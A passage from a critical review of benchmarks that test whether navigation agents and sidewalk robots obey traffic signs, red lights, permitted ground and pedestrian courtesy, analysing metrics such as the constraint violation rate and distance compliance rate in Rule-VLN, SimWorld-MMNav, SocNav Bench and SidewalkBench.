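Wen and colleagues acknowledge that edit quality depends on the complexity of the scene and on the reference pictures. One could test legibility directly by showing people the edited panoramas at the resolution the agents receive and asking them which moves are still legal. If people got one sign in ten wrong, the pictures would probably cause some of the agents' violations too.

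The editing might also confuse an agent in ways unrelated to rules, for instance by covering a landmark. Mehta and colleagues faced a similar question about their blurring. An existing type of agent that they ran on the blurred panoramas completed 12.8% of the test trips, compared with 10.7% in the original work. They had also changed the training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of blurring, but it does not suggest serious harm. For Rule-VLN, researchers could pick trips on which the added signs leave the original route legal, and run the agents on both the edited and the original photographs. Any fall in task completion on the edited photographs would then come from the editing or from a mistaken reaction to a sign.

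### One sign from several viewpoints

A real sign usually appears larger as a driver approaches it, but in Rule-VLN the same sign can look different from one panorama to the next. Wen and colleagues attribute this limitation to working with separate photographs and suggest adding three-dimensional constraints.

The inconsistency would have little effect on an agent that judges each panorama on its own, but an agent that combines evidence from several views might dismiss a sign that changes shape or position between them. On a real street, the extra views would help that agent, so the test could underestimate agents with a good memory.

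The signs also stand where a driver would expect them, because the photographs come from a car and the editing software places each sign by the road. A delivery robot on the sidewalk sees the street from a lower camera and a different angle. Parked cars could hide a sign that is clearly visible in the panorama, and a sign that faces traffic might appear almost edge-on. Rule-VLN does not test whether a robot could find the signs from the sidewalk.

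### Directions that no longer fit

When an added sign closes a street on the route, the agent still has the original directions. Suppose the directions are to turn right at the first light and stop at the second awning on the left, but the new sign forbids the right turn. The agent has to continue to another street, go round the block and recognise where it has rejoined the route. If it comes back from the opposite end of the street, the awning will be on its right.

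The directions for a *Touchdown* trip average about 90 words, so a detour can disrupt a lot of text. Chen and colleagues report that people who followed the directions on the original streets found the hidden bear in 89.1% of cases within two attempts by different workers. That figure does not carry over to the edited streets, where an agent could read every sign correctly and still fail to arrive because it got lost on a detour. A lower task completion rate in Rule-VLN is therefore not in itself evidence that an agent ignores signs. Violations are better evidence, and having people attempt the same edited trips would show how much the detours alone reduce task completion.

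### Tests with changing lights and moving people

Rule-VLN tests which way an agent may go, and the permitted directions never change while the agent waits. *DynamicVLN* (Sun, Qiu and Aoki, 2025) tests when an agent should pause. It uses CARLA, a driving simulator, to generate 11,261 routes with points five metres apart, and adds a "temporal stop" action that lets the agent wait and then continue. Its ten scenarios include a traffic light turning red, a stop sign, an ambulance, a child running across the road and heavy fog. Traffic lights and signs feature in 3,370 of the routes.

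The written directions do not mention the pauses, so the agent has to infer them from what it sees. The correct moments to pause come from the recorded speed of a car that the simulator drove automatically. This avoids the need for a table written by a language model, but it assumes that the automatic driver stops at the right times.

The scoring is less suited to testing rule compliance than the scenarios are. Sun and colleagues use six measures of arrival and closeness to the reference route, none of which counts how often an agent runs a red light or ignores a stop sign. On 261 test trips in one simulated town, their agent completed 2.74%, compared with 1.65% for ORAR, an older agent without a detector for sudden events. The difference is about three trips, too few to show that the detector improved rule compliance. *DaViNCi* (2026), a newer dataset for vehicles, adds continuous movement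 to traffic scenarios, so its agents do not jump between fixed points.

Testing courtesy norms requires moving people. *HA-VLN 2.0* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) places 910 animated human figures in scans of 90 buildings, with 111 of the figures outdoors. Some stand in groups, and others walk or climb stairs. The 16,844 instructions describe people's activities as well as the route, and one tells the agent to avoid a couple chatting near a bar. The benchmark has no traffic signs. It scores collisions with people and sets a personal-space threshold, which is 3 metres when the agent jumps between panoramas.

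In HA-VLN 2.0, Dong and colleagues tested the effect of those jumps by lengthening an agent's step from 0.25 metres to 1 metre and checking for collisions only where each step ended. The total collision rate fell from 4.71 to 0.63, and the success rate rose from 21% to 26%. When they divided each step into four parts and checked each one, the success rate dropped close to zero, because the agent had been passing through people between checks. Rule-VLN can still detect a forbidden turn when an agent jumps, because the turn is a link between two panoramas.

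## What agents did when the signs appeared

### How the violation rate works

Wen and colleagues measure rule-keeping on the edited streets with the constraint violation rate (CVR). Its formula is

CVR = (1/N) Σ Vᵢ / Eᵢ

where N is the number of trips, Vᵢ is the number of violations on trip i, and Eᵢ is the number of exposures on that trip, meaning steps with a sign nearby. Each trip gets its own rate, and CVR is the average of those rates.

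Here is the calculation for two invented trips, one long and one short:

| | Exposures | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long trip | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Short trip | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| CVR (average of the two rates) | | | 30% |
| All steps pooled | 22 | 3 | 13.6% |

The violation on the short trip adds 25 points to CVR, while each violation on the long trip adds only 2.5. This averaging stops a few long, wandering trips from dominating the result, but it also makes CVR differ from the chance that an agent breaks a rule at any given step, which is 13.6% in this example.

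CVR also doesn't measure the share of signs that an agent disobeys, because it divides violations by exposures, which Wen and colleagues describe only as steps with a sign close by. Suppose a sign counts as close by at its own panorama and at the panoramas just before and after it. An agent that drives straight through every No Entry sign then has three exposures for each violation, so its CVR is 33% even though it obeyed none of the signs. A CVR of 33% could therefore mean that an agent ignored a third of the signs or nearly all of them.

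### Four agents and their scores

Wen and colleagues tested four agents, none of which its developers had designed to obey signs.

*Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas* (Schumann and Riezler, 2022) introduced ORAR, a small neural network that takes in the directions, a numerical summary of the panorama and the number of links leading out of it. Loc4plan (2024) is also small, with 11 million adjustable parameters.

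*VELMA* (Schumann, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model that cannot take images to make the decisions. Before the trip, the model lists the landmarks that the directions mention. At each step, CLIP checks which landmarks are in view, and the language model receives the result in words, along with the type of junction ("There is a 4-way intersection"). This agent has almost no way to detect an added sign. At most, CLIP might mistake it for a sign that the directions mention.

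Xu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained FLAME, a VLM with 8 billion parameters, first to describe street views, then to summarise routes, and finally to copy the moves in *Touchdown*'s example routes. Of the four agents, it had the best chance of reading a sign.

The table gives the results without any added rule checker, in percent.

| | No signs | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
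| **Task completion (TC)** | | | | | |
| ORAR | 29.60 | 11.81 | 10.02 | 9.69 | 6.37 |
| Loc4plan | 32.90 | 13.01 | 10.95 | 10.42 | 7.30 |
| VELMA | 27.38 | 14.80 | 13.93 | 12.21 | 9.16 |
| FLAME | 40.20 | 24.36 | 17.90 | 11.43 | 8.95 |
| **Constraint violation rate (CVR)** | | | | | |
| ORAR | | 39.48 | 38.55 | 40.22 | 32.50 |
| Loc4plan | | 39.45 | 38.67 | 40.80 | 33.42 |
| VELMA | | 29.01 | 33.30 | 31.69 | 23.77 |
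| FLAME | | 21.17 | 33.68 | 41.79 | 33.89 |

The scores without signs are from Xu and colleagues' results on the ordinary *Touchdown* test. Wen and colleagues ran their own sign-free test, Level 0, but they show its results in a bar chart and leave them out of their results table. The scores used here in place of Level 0 come from different runs, and scores can change a good deal with the set-up. For example, when Xu and colleagues gave ORAR the same narrow view as FLAME, its TC dropped from 29.60% to 21.34% with no signs involved.

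FLAME's TC fell the most, by almost two thirds between level 1 and level 4. From level 3 on, FLAME completed fewer trips than VELMA.

### Why fewer trips reached the goal

TC fell for all four agents at every level when the signs appeared, including VELMA, which can hardly notice them. This is unexpected because an agent that cannot read signs should make the same moves as before, so it would break many rules but arrive just as often.

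Some of the gap between the published scores and the Rule-VLN scores may have nothing to do with signs. On a trip with no added sign along the route, the agent gets the same photographs and the same choice of moves as before, so it should do equally well. Suppose each agent has one success rate on those trips and a lower one on trips with a sign. Its overall TC would then fall in a straight line as the share of trips with signs rose from 31% at level 1 to 91% at level 4. The scores do lie close to such lines, within about 1.2 points for every agent. Extending the lines in both directions gives a rough estimate of the two success rates:

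| | Published TC, no signs | Estimated TC on trips without a sign | Estimated TC on trips with a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORAR | 30% | 15% | 6% |
| Loc4plan | 33% | 16% | 7% |
| VELMA | 27% | 18% | 9% |
| FLAME | 40% | 32% | 6% |

Most of FLAME's loss is on trips with a sign, while more than half of the gap for ORAR and Loc4plan is already there on trips without one. Differences in set-up could explain this, since Wen and colleagues retrained the agents that use partial views, such as FLAME, and may have processed the panoramas differently from the original developers.

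The estimate could also be wrong. If the Level 1 signs fell on trips that ORAR had previously completed, its success rate on the remaining trips would look too low. Wen and colleagues describe a "catastrophic performance collapse" from Level 0 for every type of agent, which supports this explanation if they ran Level 0 with the same set-up. The Level 0 numbers would show whether it is correct.

### What happened at a forbidden move

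The loss on trips with signs depends on how the test handles a forbidden move. The software could block the move, allow it but count the trip as a failure, or allow it and only record a violation. Wen and colleagues do not state which they did, and the clues in their work conflict.

Agents could apparently still take forbidden links, although Wen and colleagues define the task as reaching the goal using only permitted links and describe the construction of the benchmark as "dynamic graph modification", both of which suggest that forbidden links are closed. If the links were missing, agents could not take them and CVR would be zero. Wen and colleagues also illustrate a trip on which Loc4plan and FLAME go straight ahead past a prohibitory sign. They take their definition of TC from *Touchdown*, where success depends only on where the agent stops.

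The agents' distance from the goal when they stopped (SPD) helps to narrow this down. If the software allowed forbidden moves and only marked the trips as failures, an agent that ignored signs would stop in the same places and its SPD would stay the same. But FLAME's SPD rose from 17.12 at level 1 to 26.29 at level 4, on a graph where most routes are 35 to 45 panoramas long, and the other three agents' SPD rose by 2 to 3. So the agents probably did end up further away, either because the software refused some moves or ended trips early, or because the agents changed course. However, Wen and colleagues may have measured SPD along permitted links only, in which case a closed street could increase the distance even if the agent stopped in the same place.

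Closing links would also interfere with the agents' navigation in ways unrelated to reading signs. ORAR relies heavily on the number of links at a panorama to recognise a junction. When Schumann and Riezler removed that input, ORAR's TC in a part of Manhattan it had not trained on fell from 14.9% to 4.3%. If a closed street no longer counted as a link, a crossroads would look like a three-way junction to ORAR. VELMA could also go the wrong way, because in the version of the street graph that Schumann and colleagues built for it, "right" means the rightmost of the links ahead. If the right-hand street were removed, the same command could send the agent straight on.

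The altered photographs are a weaker explanation. Schumann and Riezler trained a version of ORAR with no images at all, and it completed 13.3% of the ordinary test trips, more than the full ORAR managed at any level of Rule-VLN, where most of each photograph was intact. The comparison isn't exact, because an agent that has learned to use images may cope worse with misleading ones than an agent that never had any. But VELMA's results also count against this explanation. It gets only a few words about each scene, and its estimated success rate was still only half as high on trips with a sign.

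Few agents seem to have noticed a sign and found a way round it. Dividing success weighted by path length (SPL) by TC gives the average directness of an agent's successful trips. For FLAME, this was 0.77 at level 1 and 0.70 at level 4, so the trips that it completed were only slightly more roundabout on the hardest level. (If Wen and colleagues used the shortest permitted route as the reference, a legal detour would not lower this figure.)

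Most of the loss on trips with signs therefore probably comes from how the test handles forbidden moves, and little from the edited photographs. The published figures do not allow an exact split, but two more runs would. In the first, the agents would see the edited photographs but could use every link without penalty, so any fall in TC would come from the images. In the second, they would see the original photographs while the software applied the Rule-VLN restrictions, so any fall would come from the restrictions.

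### When the directions lead past the sign

Rule-VLN keeps the original directions, so on many of these trips the agent is instructed to do what the sign forbids. An agent that turns right at a no-right-turn sign may have missed the sign, but it may also be following its instructions.

The agents' training had not prepared them for this conflict. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLN-NF* that conventional VLN benchmarks assume instructions are feasible.

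Schumann and Riezler's experiments suggest that an agent can rely heavily on the directions. The researchers split each trip into facing the right way at the start, taking the right turns and stopping in the right place, and tested each part by supplying the correct moves for the other two. When ORAR had to choose only the turns, the full version completed 81.1% of the test trips and the version without images completed 73.3%. In the unfamiliar part of Manhattan, the version without images did better, at 57.9% against 52.4%. ORAR can evidently choose most of its turns from the text and the layout of the junctions. When the researchers hid the names of objects in the directions, TC barely changed, but hiding words such as "left" and "right" clearly lowered it.

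The conflict can also make a better navigator look less compliant. If a sign forbids a turn in the directions, an agent that follows the directions accurately reaches the junction and makes the forbidden turn, while one that gets lost earlier never reaches the sign. FLAME had the highest TC of the four on ordinary streets, and at levels 3 and 4 it also had the highest CVR, though only by a small margin over ORAR and Loc4plan.

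When the sign is a legal prohibition, the robot should clearly obey it over its directions. Someone who tells a delivery robot to turn right at the bank presumably wants the parcel delivered and doesn't care about that particular turn. But a *Touchdown* agent has only a description of the route, with no address or coordinates for its destination, so if it leaves the route it may have no way to find the goal. This would be a much smaller problem for a robot with a map, so the Rule-VLN results may exaggerate how often such a robot would follow its directions over a sign.

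Researchers could measure the effect of the conflict between the directions and the signs by rewriting the directions to describe a legal route and leaving the signs in place. The old directions would account for any violations that disappeared. Any remaining violations would be harder to excuse, because the directions would no longer require them. Researchers could also keep the old directions and add one sentence telling the agent to obey all signs, even where they contradict the route. This second test would be informative only for agents that can use such a sentence, which probably excludes ORAR.

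### Why violations fell at the hardest level

FLAME's CVR rose from 21.17% to 33.68% and then 41.79% as the test got harder, but fell to 33.89% at level 4.

CVR also fell between levels 3 and 4 for the other agents, by 7.7 points for ORAR, 7.4 for Loc4plan, and 7.9 for both VELMA and FLAME. These agents work in very different ways, and VELMA gets almost no information about the signs, so they are unlikely to have all become more careful by about the same amount. Something about level 4 itself is a more likely cause.

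One possible explanation is that agents have more harmless exposures at level 4. The level 4 signs stand where more trips pass, so an agent may come near more signs that do not restrict the move it wants to make. Suppose an agent commits one violation in three exposures, a rate of 33%. If it also goes straight on past a no-left-turn sign during the same trip, and this adds two exposures, its rate falls to 20% even though it still commits the same violation.

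Stopping early can also lower CVR. On a route with four signs, an agent that goes all the way might have 12 exposures and commit 4 violations. A second agent that stops after two steps near the first sign, before reaching the forbidden move, would have a rate of zero but would not complete its delivery. The rule checker without a detour map came close to this, with the lowest CVR and the lowest TC in its comparison. If agents gave up or got stuck sooner at level 4, their CVR could fall for the same reason. Getting stuck could also raise CVR if the software refuses a forbidden move and counts a new violation each time the agent tries it again. Average path lengths and the number of violations per trip would help distinguish these cases.

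On some trips, the agent never comes near a sign. These trips have no violations and no exposures, so their CVR is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Whoever computes CVR has to leave them out or count them as zero. The choice matters most at level 1, where about 69% of the routes have no added sign.

ORAR's result offers a clue to how trips without exposures enter the average. If they counted as zero, and ORAR met signs only on the 31.44% of trips with a sign on the route, its CVR at level 1 could not exceed 31.44%, but it was 39.48%. So either Wen and colleagues left out the trips without exposures, or ORAR often met signs after losing its way, which is plausible because it failed on 88% of its trips.

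How trips without exposures are counted could reverse FLAME's trend. If they count as zero, part of the rise in CVR from level 1 to level 3 comes from more trips having signs. Dividing FLAME's CVR by the share of trips with a sign on the route gives 67%, 61%, 56% and 37% for the four levels, which is a fall at every step. These figures are only illustrative because the calculation ignores signs that the agent met off its route, but they are a reason not to take the published rise as evidence that FLAME got worse at obeying signs.

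### Whether any agent used the signs

A violation rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often an agent would break the rules if it could not see the signs. Even a random agent would make some legal moves, because most signs leave at least one direction open. The obvious control would be to run each agent on the original photographs with all the links open and count how often it makes a move that the added signs would have forbidden. If its CVR on the edited photographs were no lower under the same conditions, it would not be using the signs.

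VELMA is the closest to such a control among the published results. Its CVR was nearly the same as FLAME's at level 2 and about 10 points lower at levels 3 and 4. An agent that gets almost no information about the signs thus did as well as FLAME or better, despite FLAME's widened view. The two agents take different routes and meet different signs, so this does not prove that FLAME failed to use the signs, but these figures give little or no evidence that it did use them.

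The exception is Level 1, where FLAME's CVR was 8 points lower than VELMA's. FLAME may have read some of the signs there. It may also have stayed on its route more often, which would give it fewer chances to break a rule because most Level 1 routes have no added signs.

### Older agents on still streets

Wen and colleagues' results support the view that agents of this type should not be relied on to obey signs without help. The results don't establish their conclusion that current models are "entirely blind" to the fine detail of rules, because an agent that recognised a sign but still followed the directions it was given would get the same score.

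It is also a stretch to call the four agents "current" in late 2026, since none of them is a frontier model. FLAME, the most capable of the four, dates from August 2024. Xu and colleagues built it on OpenFlamingo and LLaMA, two older openly available models, and its full training took 14 hours on a single GPU. A newer model would probably recognise a No Entry sign more often, and it might also infer that directions written before the sign went up no longer apply. But it could recognise the sign and still follow the directions, so a test of newer models would need the rewritten directions as well as the original ones.

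The test uses still photographs, so an agent that enters a one-way street from the wrong end never meets an oncoming car. CVR gives that move the same weight as a forbidden U-turn on an empty road, and the test therefore cannot measure how often a violation would endanger someone. It also has no working traffic signals or pedestrians who react to the robot, so an agent that would drive through every red light, or through a group of people on a crosswalk, could still have a CVR of zero.

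## Simulated cities: red lights and permitted ground

Testing whether a robot waits for a green light or stays on the sidewalk requires a simulator in which time passes and the robot can stand anywhere. Zhuang and colleagues run a navigation test, SimWorld-MMNav, in their simulated cities and count red-light violations. Guo and colleagues compared training data for their SocialNav model on SocNav Bench, a 180-trip test that measures how much of each trip a robot spends on permitted ground.

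### Generated cities with working traffic lights

Zhuang and colleagues' software generates each city from scratch in Unreal Engine 5, a video-game engine. It creates a branching network of roads, then adds buildings along them, followed by trees, benches, cones and parked cars, and finally traffic. The streets look realistic but do not copy any real place. *UrbanGround* (2026), which compares urban simulators, lists real-city geography and a three-dimensional pedestrian network among the features this simulator lacks.

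The test has 200 easy trips and 200 hard ones, two on each of 200 maps. A trip averages 500 metres and consists of two to four instructions. The streets are empty in the easy set. The hard set adds obstacles, pedestrians and vehicles, and Zhuang and colleagues count collisions and red-light violations only in this set. A trip ends in failure if the robot wrongly declares an instruction complete.

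Simulated pedestrians and cars start across an intersection only if the light is green and will stay green for more than 15 seconds, so they are unlikely to be partway across when it changes. The robot gets camera images, a depth image, a compass heading and a version of the scene with trees, buildings, roads and sidewalks marked by colour. None of these inputs shows how long a green light will last.

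### Scores on the hard set

Zhuang and colleagues ran three general-purpose VLMs on the hard set.

| Model | Trips completed | Instructions completed | Red-light violations | Collisions with people or vehicles | Collisions with fixed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.08% | 34.38% | 3.02 | 10.37 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 32.29% | 7.875 | 4.29 | 3.21 |
| QwenVL 2.5 72B | 0% | 23.86% | 2.86 | 11.73 | 5.0 |

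The appendix defines the red-light measure as the number of actions that violate traffic-light rules during navigation. The reported values are decimals, so they appear to be averages per trip, with GPT-4o committing about three violations on each.

The averages probably don't cover all 200 trips. Four successes out of 200 would be 2.0% and five would be 2.5%, so GPT-4o's 2.08% must come from a different number of trips, and one success in 48 would match it. If so, GPT-4o's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 11%, and its single success does not show that it navigates better than the other two models. QwenVL's 2.86 violations per trip cannot be an average over 48 trips, so the models may not all have run the same trips.

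None of these three models completed a trip on the easy set either. The models that completed some easy trips have no red-light score. OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro, which reason at length before answering, completed 5.0% and 8.3% of easy trips, but Zhuang and colleagues considered them too slow for live traffic. They also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on routes from other generated cities. It completed 4.0% of easy trips and 52% of the instructions, but they did not report a hard-set result for it.

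### When stopping counts as a violation

Gemini's count is more than two and a half times that of either other model. Zhuang and colleagues explain that this came from how Gemini stopped for red lights, rather than from a tendency to ignore them. It often froze after detecting a red light, even when it was already inside the intersection, and the count rose while it stood there.

The unit used to count violations can change which robot scores better. Suppose a road takes four actions to cross. One robot ignores a red light and crosses, taking all four actions on red. A second robot starts on green, sees the light change when it is halfway across, and stays still for ten actions until the light is green again. If every action inside the intersection on red is a violation, the first robot has four violations and the second has ten, so the robot that ignored the light gets the better score.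 If the test counts only crossings that begin on red, the first robot has one violation and the second has none.

The second robot's behaviour is still dangerous, because it is standing in the road when the cross traffic usually has a green light. It should have finished crossing or gone back. But this fault needs a different fix from running a red light. A robot that ignores the light has to learn to look for it, while one that freezes already reacts to the light and has to learn that "stop on red" applies only at the kerb. It could also copy the simulated pedestrians and start crossing only when enough green time is left, if it had a way to know how much was left.

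A better test would report the share of red lights at which the robot started to cross and the time it spent standing in the road. Calculating that share requires the number of red lights the robot met, which Zhuang and colleagues do not give. Without that number, a robot that gets lost before the first intersection is simply recorded as never crossing on red. This could have happened here, because the models often had trouble finding intersections. Among the common failures on the way to an intersection, 53% were misjudged distances and 28% were failures to detect the intersection.

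QwenVL had the lowest red-light count and also made the least progress towards the goal, so it may simply have met fewer lights. Differences in progress are less likely to explain Gemini's high count. On average, Gemini closed 30% of the distance to the goal and GPT-4o closed 25%, a much smaller gap than the one between their violations. (Progress is only a rough guide to distance travelled, since GPT-4o often overshot the goal and got no credit for the trip.)

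The red-light count is also hard to use as a measure of danger, because Gemini had the most red-light violations but the fewest collisions with pedestrians and vehicles, at 4.29 per trip compared with more than 10 for each of the others. Freezing may have contributed to both results, since a robot is less likely to walk into people when it is standing still.

In its simulated Zurich, *WayTrace* measures the share of road crossings that the robot makes outside the zebra stripes. Freezing cannot inflate this share in the same way, because each crossing counts once, however long it takes. *WayTrace* also measures the share of the path that the robot travels on the road instead of the sidewalk. The ten routes include only 14 road crossings, so a single bad crossing in one run through the routes changes the crossing figure by 7 percentage points.

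### Whether the models could wait

The red-light counts also depend on what the models were told and allowed to do. Zhuang and colleagues split each decision into two steps. A VLM first describes the images, then a text-only model reads the description and picks the next actions. The published prompt for the first step lists landmarks, obstacles and intersections to describe but does not mention traffic lights. If the description leaves out a red light, the second model cannot take it into account.

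The published prompt for the second step doesn't mention traffic lights either. It lists six valid actions: three moves of 5 metres (forward, left and right), two turns, and declaring the instruction complete. It requires at least one action each time and has no option to wait. A model that followed this prompt exactly could avoid crossing on red only by turning on the spot, stepping sideways or falsely reporting that it had finished. Elsewhere, Zhuang and colleagues include staying still among the robot's actions, and Gemini's freezing suggests that this action was available on the hard set, so the prompts for that set may have been different.

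The same prompt encourages the model to plan several moves at once when the path is clear, and gives the example of five moves forward, or 25 metres. That is enough to cross many streets, and the light could change before the robot has finished.

A violation in this test could therefore mean that the model did not detect the light, detected it but left it out of the description, had no instruction to obey it, had no way to wait, or was carrying out a plan made while the light was green. Adding a wait action and one sentence about red lights to the prompts would remove two of these explanations. If the number of violations then fell sharply, that would mean the original prompts had caused many of them.

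The developers of GPT-4o (2024), Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and QwenVL 2.5 (2025) have also since replaced all three models. Nobody appears to have published results for newer models on this test, so its counts are poor evidence of how often a robot with a current model would cross on red.

### Nine scanned places

SocNav Bench uses digital copies of three real parks, three streets, two offices and a campus, which together cover about 73,000 square metres. Guo and colleagues captured these places and rebuilt them with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a great many small, soft-edged blobs of colour so that a computer can draw it from any viewpoint. A physics simulator handles movement and collisions. Every navigation model steers the same simulated four-legged robot with the same walking controller, so differences in the scores should come from the models.

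Simulated pedestrians walk through the scenes at about 1 metre a second, with at most six per 100 metres of path. They follow their own routes and do not cooperate with the robot. A trip counts as a success if the robot gets within 3 metres of the goal with at most two collisions.

SocNav Bench gives the robot the coordinates of its goal instead of directions in words, so it does not fully test vision-and-language navigation. But it avoids a problem with Rule-VLN, where following the directions could require an agent to do what a sign forbade. In SocNav Bench, a lawn may be on the shortest line to the goal, but the robot is never instructed to cross it.

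Scoring compliance requires a map of where the robot may go. Outdoors, Guo and colleagues permit sidewalks, pedestrian streets, marked crosswalks, plazas and public stairs. They forbid lanes for cars, buses and bicycles, as well as ornamental lawns, flower beds and water. They apply these rules across their datasets, presumably including the test scenes.

Such a map labels each point as permitted or forbidden for the whole trip. A marked crosswalk is always permitted, so a robot that crossed there on red would receive no penalty. A metre on a lawn also carries the same penalty as a metre in a bus lane, although only the second is likely to get anyone hurt.

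### Separating compliance from success

The distance compliance rate (DCR) for one trip is

DCR = d_compliant / d_actual if the trip succeeds, and 0 if it fails,

where d_compliant is the distance on permitted ground and d_actual is the total distance travelled. A robot that stays on the sidewalk for 95 metres and then stops short of the goal gets zero, the same as one that spends the whole trip in traffic and fails.

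The last column below divides the published rate by the success rate to remove these zeros, as in the earlier table of training data. GNM, ViNT and NoMaD are older models that steer from camera images. They originally steered towards a picture of the goal, so Guo and colleagues retrained them to accept coordinates.

| Model | Success rate | Distance compliance rate | Compliant share on successful trips |
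|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 43.3% | 26.5% | 61% |
| ViNT | 45.6% | 31.4% | 69% |
| NoMaD | 41.1% | 29.5% | 72% |
| CityWalker | 47.8% | 36.1% | 76% |
| SocialNav | 86.1% | 82.5% | 96% |

Guo and colleagues point out that SocialNav's compliance rate is more than double CityWalker's. Most of that difference comes from SocialNav reaching the goal more often. It succeeded 1.80 times as often as CityWalker, and the compliant share of its successful trips was 1.27 times as high. These ratios multiply to give the 2.29-fold difference in the published rates. If SocialNav had been no more compliant than CityWalker on the trips it completed, its published rate would still have been 65%, or 29 points above CityWalker's.

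The remaining difference is large. On its successful trips, CityWalker traveled about 24% of the distance on forbidden ground, compared with about 4% for SocialNav. Someone worried about robots in bus lanes would care more about this sixfold reduction than about either model's published compliance rate.

The corrected figures still cover different sets of trips for the two models. CityWalker completed 86 trips and SocialNav completed 155, so SocialNav's average probably includes harder trips. CityWalker may also have left permitted ground more often on the trips it failed, which the correction does not account for. Guo and colleagues could address both problems by publishing the compliant share of every trip, including failures, and comparing the models on the trips that both completed.

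### Offices, lawns and short crossings

The two office scenes supply 40 of the 180 trips and make every model look more compliant than it would be on a street. Guo and colleagues treat all indoor floor without obstacles as permitted, so a robot in an office can hardly leave permitted ground.

If each model complied fully in the offices and succeeded as often there as outdoors, CityWalker's compliant share of successful outdoor trips would be roughly 69% instead of 76%, and SocialNav's would be roughly 95% instead of 96%, which would widen the gap between them. If CityWalker succeeded less often in the offices than outdoors, its outdoor share would be closer to 76%.

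The score also gives each trip equal weight, whatever its length, so the same violation counts more on a short trip. Half of the test trips are 20 metres long and half are 100 metres. Five metres on a lawn lowers compliance to 75% on a 20-metre trip but only to 95% on a 100-metre one.

A robot can also commit serious violations and still have a high compliance percentage. If it crosses an 8-metre road away from the crosswalk once during a 100-metre trip and otherwise stays on the sidewalk, its compliance is 92%. If it did this on every second trip of that length and complied fully on the others, it would average 96%, the same as SocialNav. A robot that never enters a road but often clips the edge of a lawn could have the same average. To distinguish between the two robots, the test would have to report the number of separate entries into vehicle lanes as well as the distance travelled on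 forbidden ground.

Small map errors could considerably affect SocialNav's 4%, though they matter little for CityWalker's 24%. *ABot-N1* (2026), a report on a newer navigation model, notes that large outdoor maps like these inevitably have slightly misplaced boundaries. A robot that keeps close to the kerb could therefore appear to leave the sidewalk when it has not.

### Newer models on permitted ground

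On this test, newer models have outperformed GNM, ViNT, NoMaD and CityWalker, which all date from 2024 or earlier. SocialNav, from November 2025, is no longer the best either. *ABot-N0* (2026) describes a successor that builds on SocialNav's data and training method and can also handle spoken-style instructions, search for objects and follow a person. On SocNav Bench, this model succeeded on 88.3% of trips and had a distance compliance rate of 85.1%, which gives a compliant share of 96% on successful trips.

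That is the same as SocialNav's share to the nearest percentage point. The newer model reached its goal on four more of the 180 trips, but these results do not show that it keeps to permitted ground any better once success is taken into account.

*ABot-N1* moved to a new test, ABotN-PointBench, with 16 indoor scenes and 15 outdoor ones. Outdoor goals are 5 to 50 metres away, and a trip with up to two collisions can again count as a success. The outdoor success rates were 48.9% for CityWalker, 72.0% for SocialNav, 76.9% for ABot-N0 and 92.9% for ABot-N1. The older models did much worse on longer trips. CityWalker, for example, reached 73% of goals within 20 metres but only 33% of those beyond 35 metres. Its successful trips on SocNav Bench may also have been mostly short.

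The new test's maps mark vehicle lanes and lawns as forbidden, but *ABot-N1* gives no separate compliance score. It argues that a robot that often cuts across vehicle lanes will fail to navigate safely, so a high success rate already implies that the robot stayed mostly on permitted ground.

Guo and colleagues' own results are evidence against this. They trained a version of SocialNav without the reward for staying clear of forbidden ground. It succeeded on 84.7% of trips, compared with 86.1% for the full model, but its distance compliance rate was only 61.4%. Its compliant share on successful trips was therefore 72%, compared with 96% for the full model. Two models can have nearly the same success rate even though one travels about seven times as much of its distance on forbidden ground.

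The argument would be stronger if ABotN-PointBench counted entering a forbidden area as a collision. *ABot-N1* suggests that it does, explaining that the allowance for outdoor collisions absorbs map errors. Even if so, a robot could enter a vehicle lane twice and still succeed. ABot-N1's score of 92.9% is good evidence that it reaches nearby goals, but does not show how much of the way the robot stays where pedestrians may walk.

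## Simulated sidewalks: giving way to people

A robot that waits for green lights and never leaves the sidewalk can still push through a bus queue. Red-light counts and permitted-ground scores would not record this, because the queue stands on ground the robot may use. Liu and colleagues tested whether robots give way by putting pedestrians in their path in SidewalkBench, a simulated benchmark released in June 2026.

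### Pedestrians on cue

SidewalkBench has two kinds of scene. Software generated 100 large environments, each 2 kilometres square, by joining straight blocks, curves and intersections and scattering objects along them. Another 11 scenes are scans of real street blocks, averaging 150 metres across. There are three sets of trials:

- 330 short trials of 10 to 20 metres, without pedestrians, on straight blocks, curves and crosswalks.
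- 800 pedestrian trials, 100 for each of eight behaviours, all in generated scenes.
- 105 long routes of more than 100 metres each, 36.5 kilometres in total.

In the pedestrian trials, the robot's position triggers the pedestrian's behaviour. For example, someone crossing from the side starts walking when the robot is within 4 metres, at a speed that causes a collision if the robot carries on unchanged. At its top speed of 1.5 metres a second, the robot has about 2.7 seconds to react. The simulator waits for each model's command, so a slow model loses none of that time. On a real sidewalk, the remote model from the Zurich trip would take about half of that time to make a single decision.

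Liu and colleagues tested nine models, including CityWalker. Four of them (MIMIC, S2E, FlowPilot and OpenPilot) learned from recordings of people steering robots along city sidewalks by remote control. Only InternVLA-N1 takes instructions in words, and its sole instruction was "Follow the sidewalk". No model received its real destination, so these trials test how the robots behave along the way, not how well they follow directions.

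### Nine models, eight encounters

To succeed, a robot normally has to reach the goal without hitting anything or leaving the sidewalk. If people are talking in a group or standing in a queue, it must go around all of them instead of passing between them. If a person is gesturing, it must stop within 3 metres in front of them. The table gives averages in percent. The third column is calculated from the published scores of the four sidewalk-trained models.

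| Encounter | Success, all nine models | Success, four sidewalk-trained models | Trials with a pedestrian collision, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pedestrian | 38.5 | 69 | |
| One person standing in the way | 32.3 | 59 | 21.4 |
| Group in conversation | 17.2 | 31 | 38.0 |
| Queue | 12.3 | 23 | 45.7 |
| Person walking towards the robot | 17.4 | 26 | 38.8 |
| Person crossing from the side | 19.8 | 42 | 41.6 |
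| Person overtaking | 43.2 | 86 | 9.1 |
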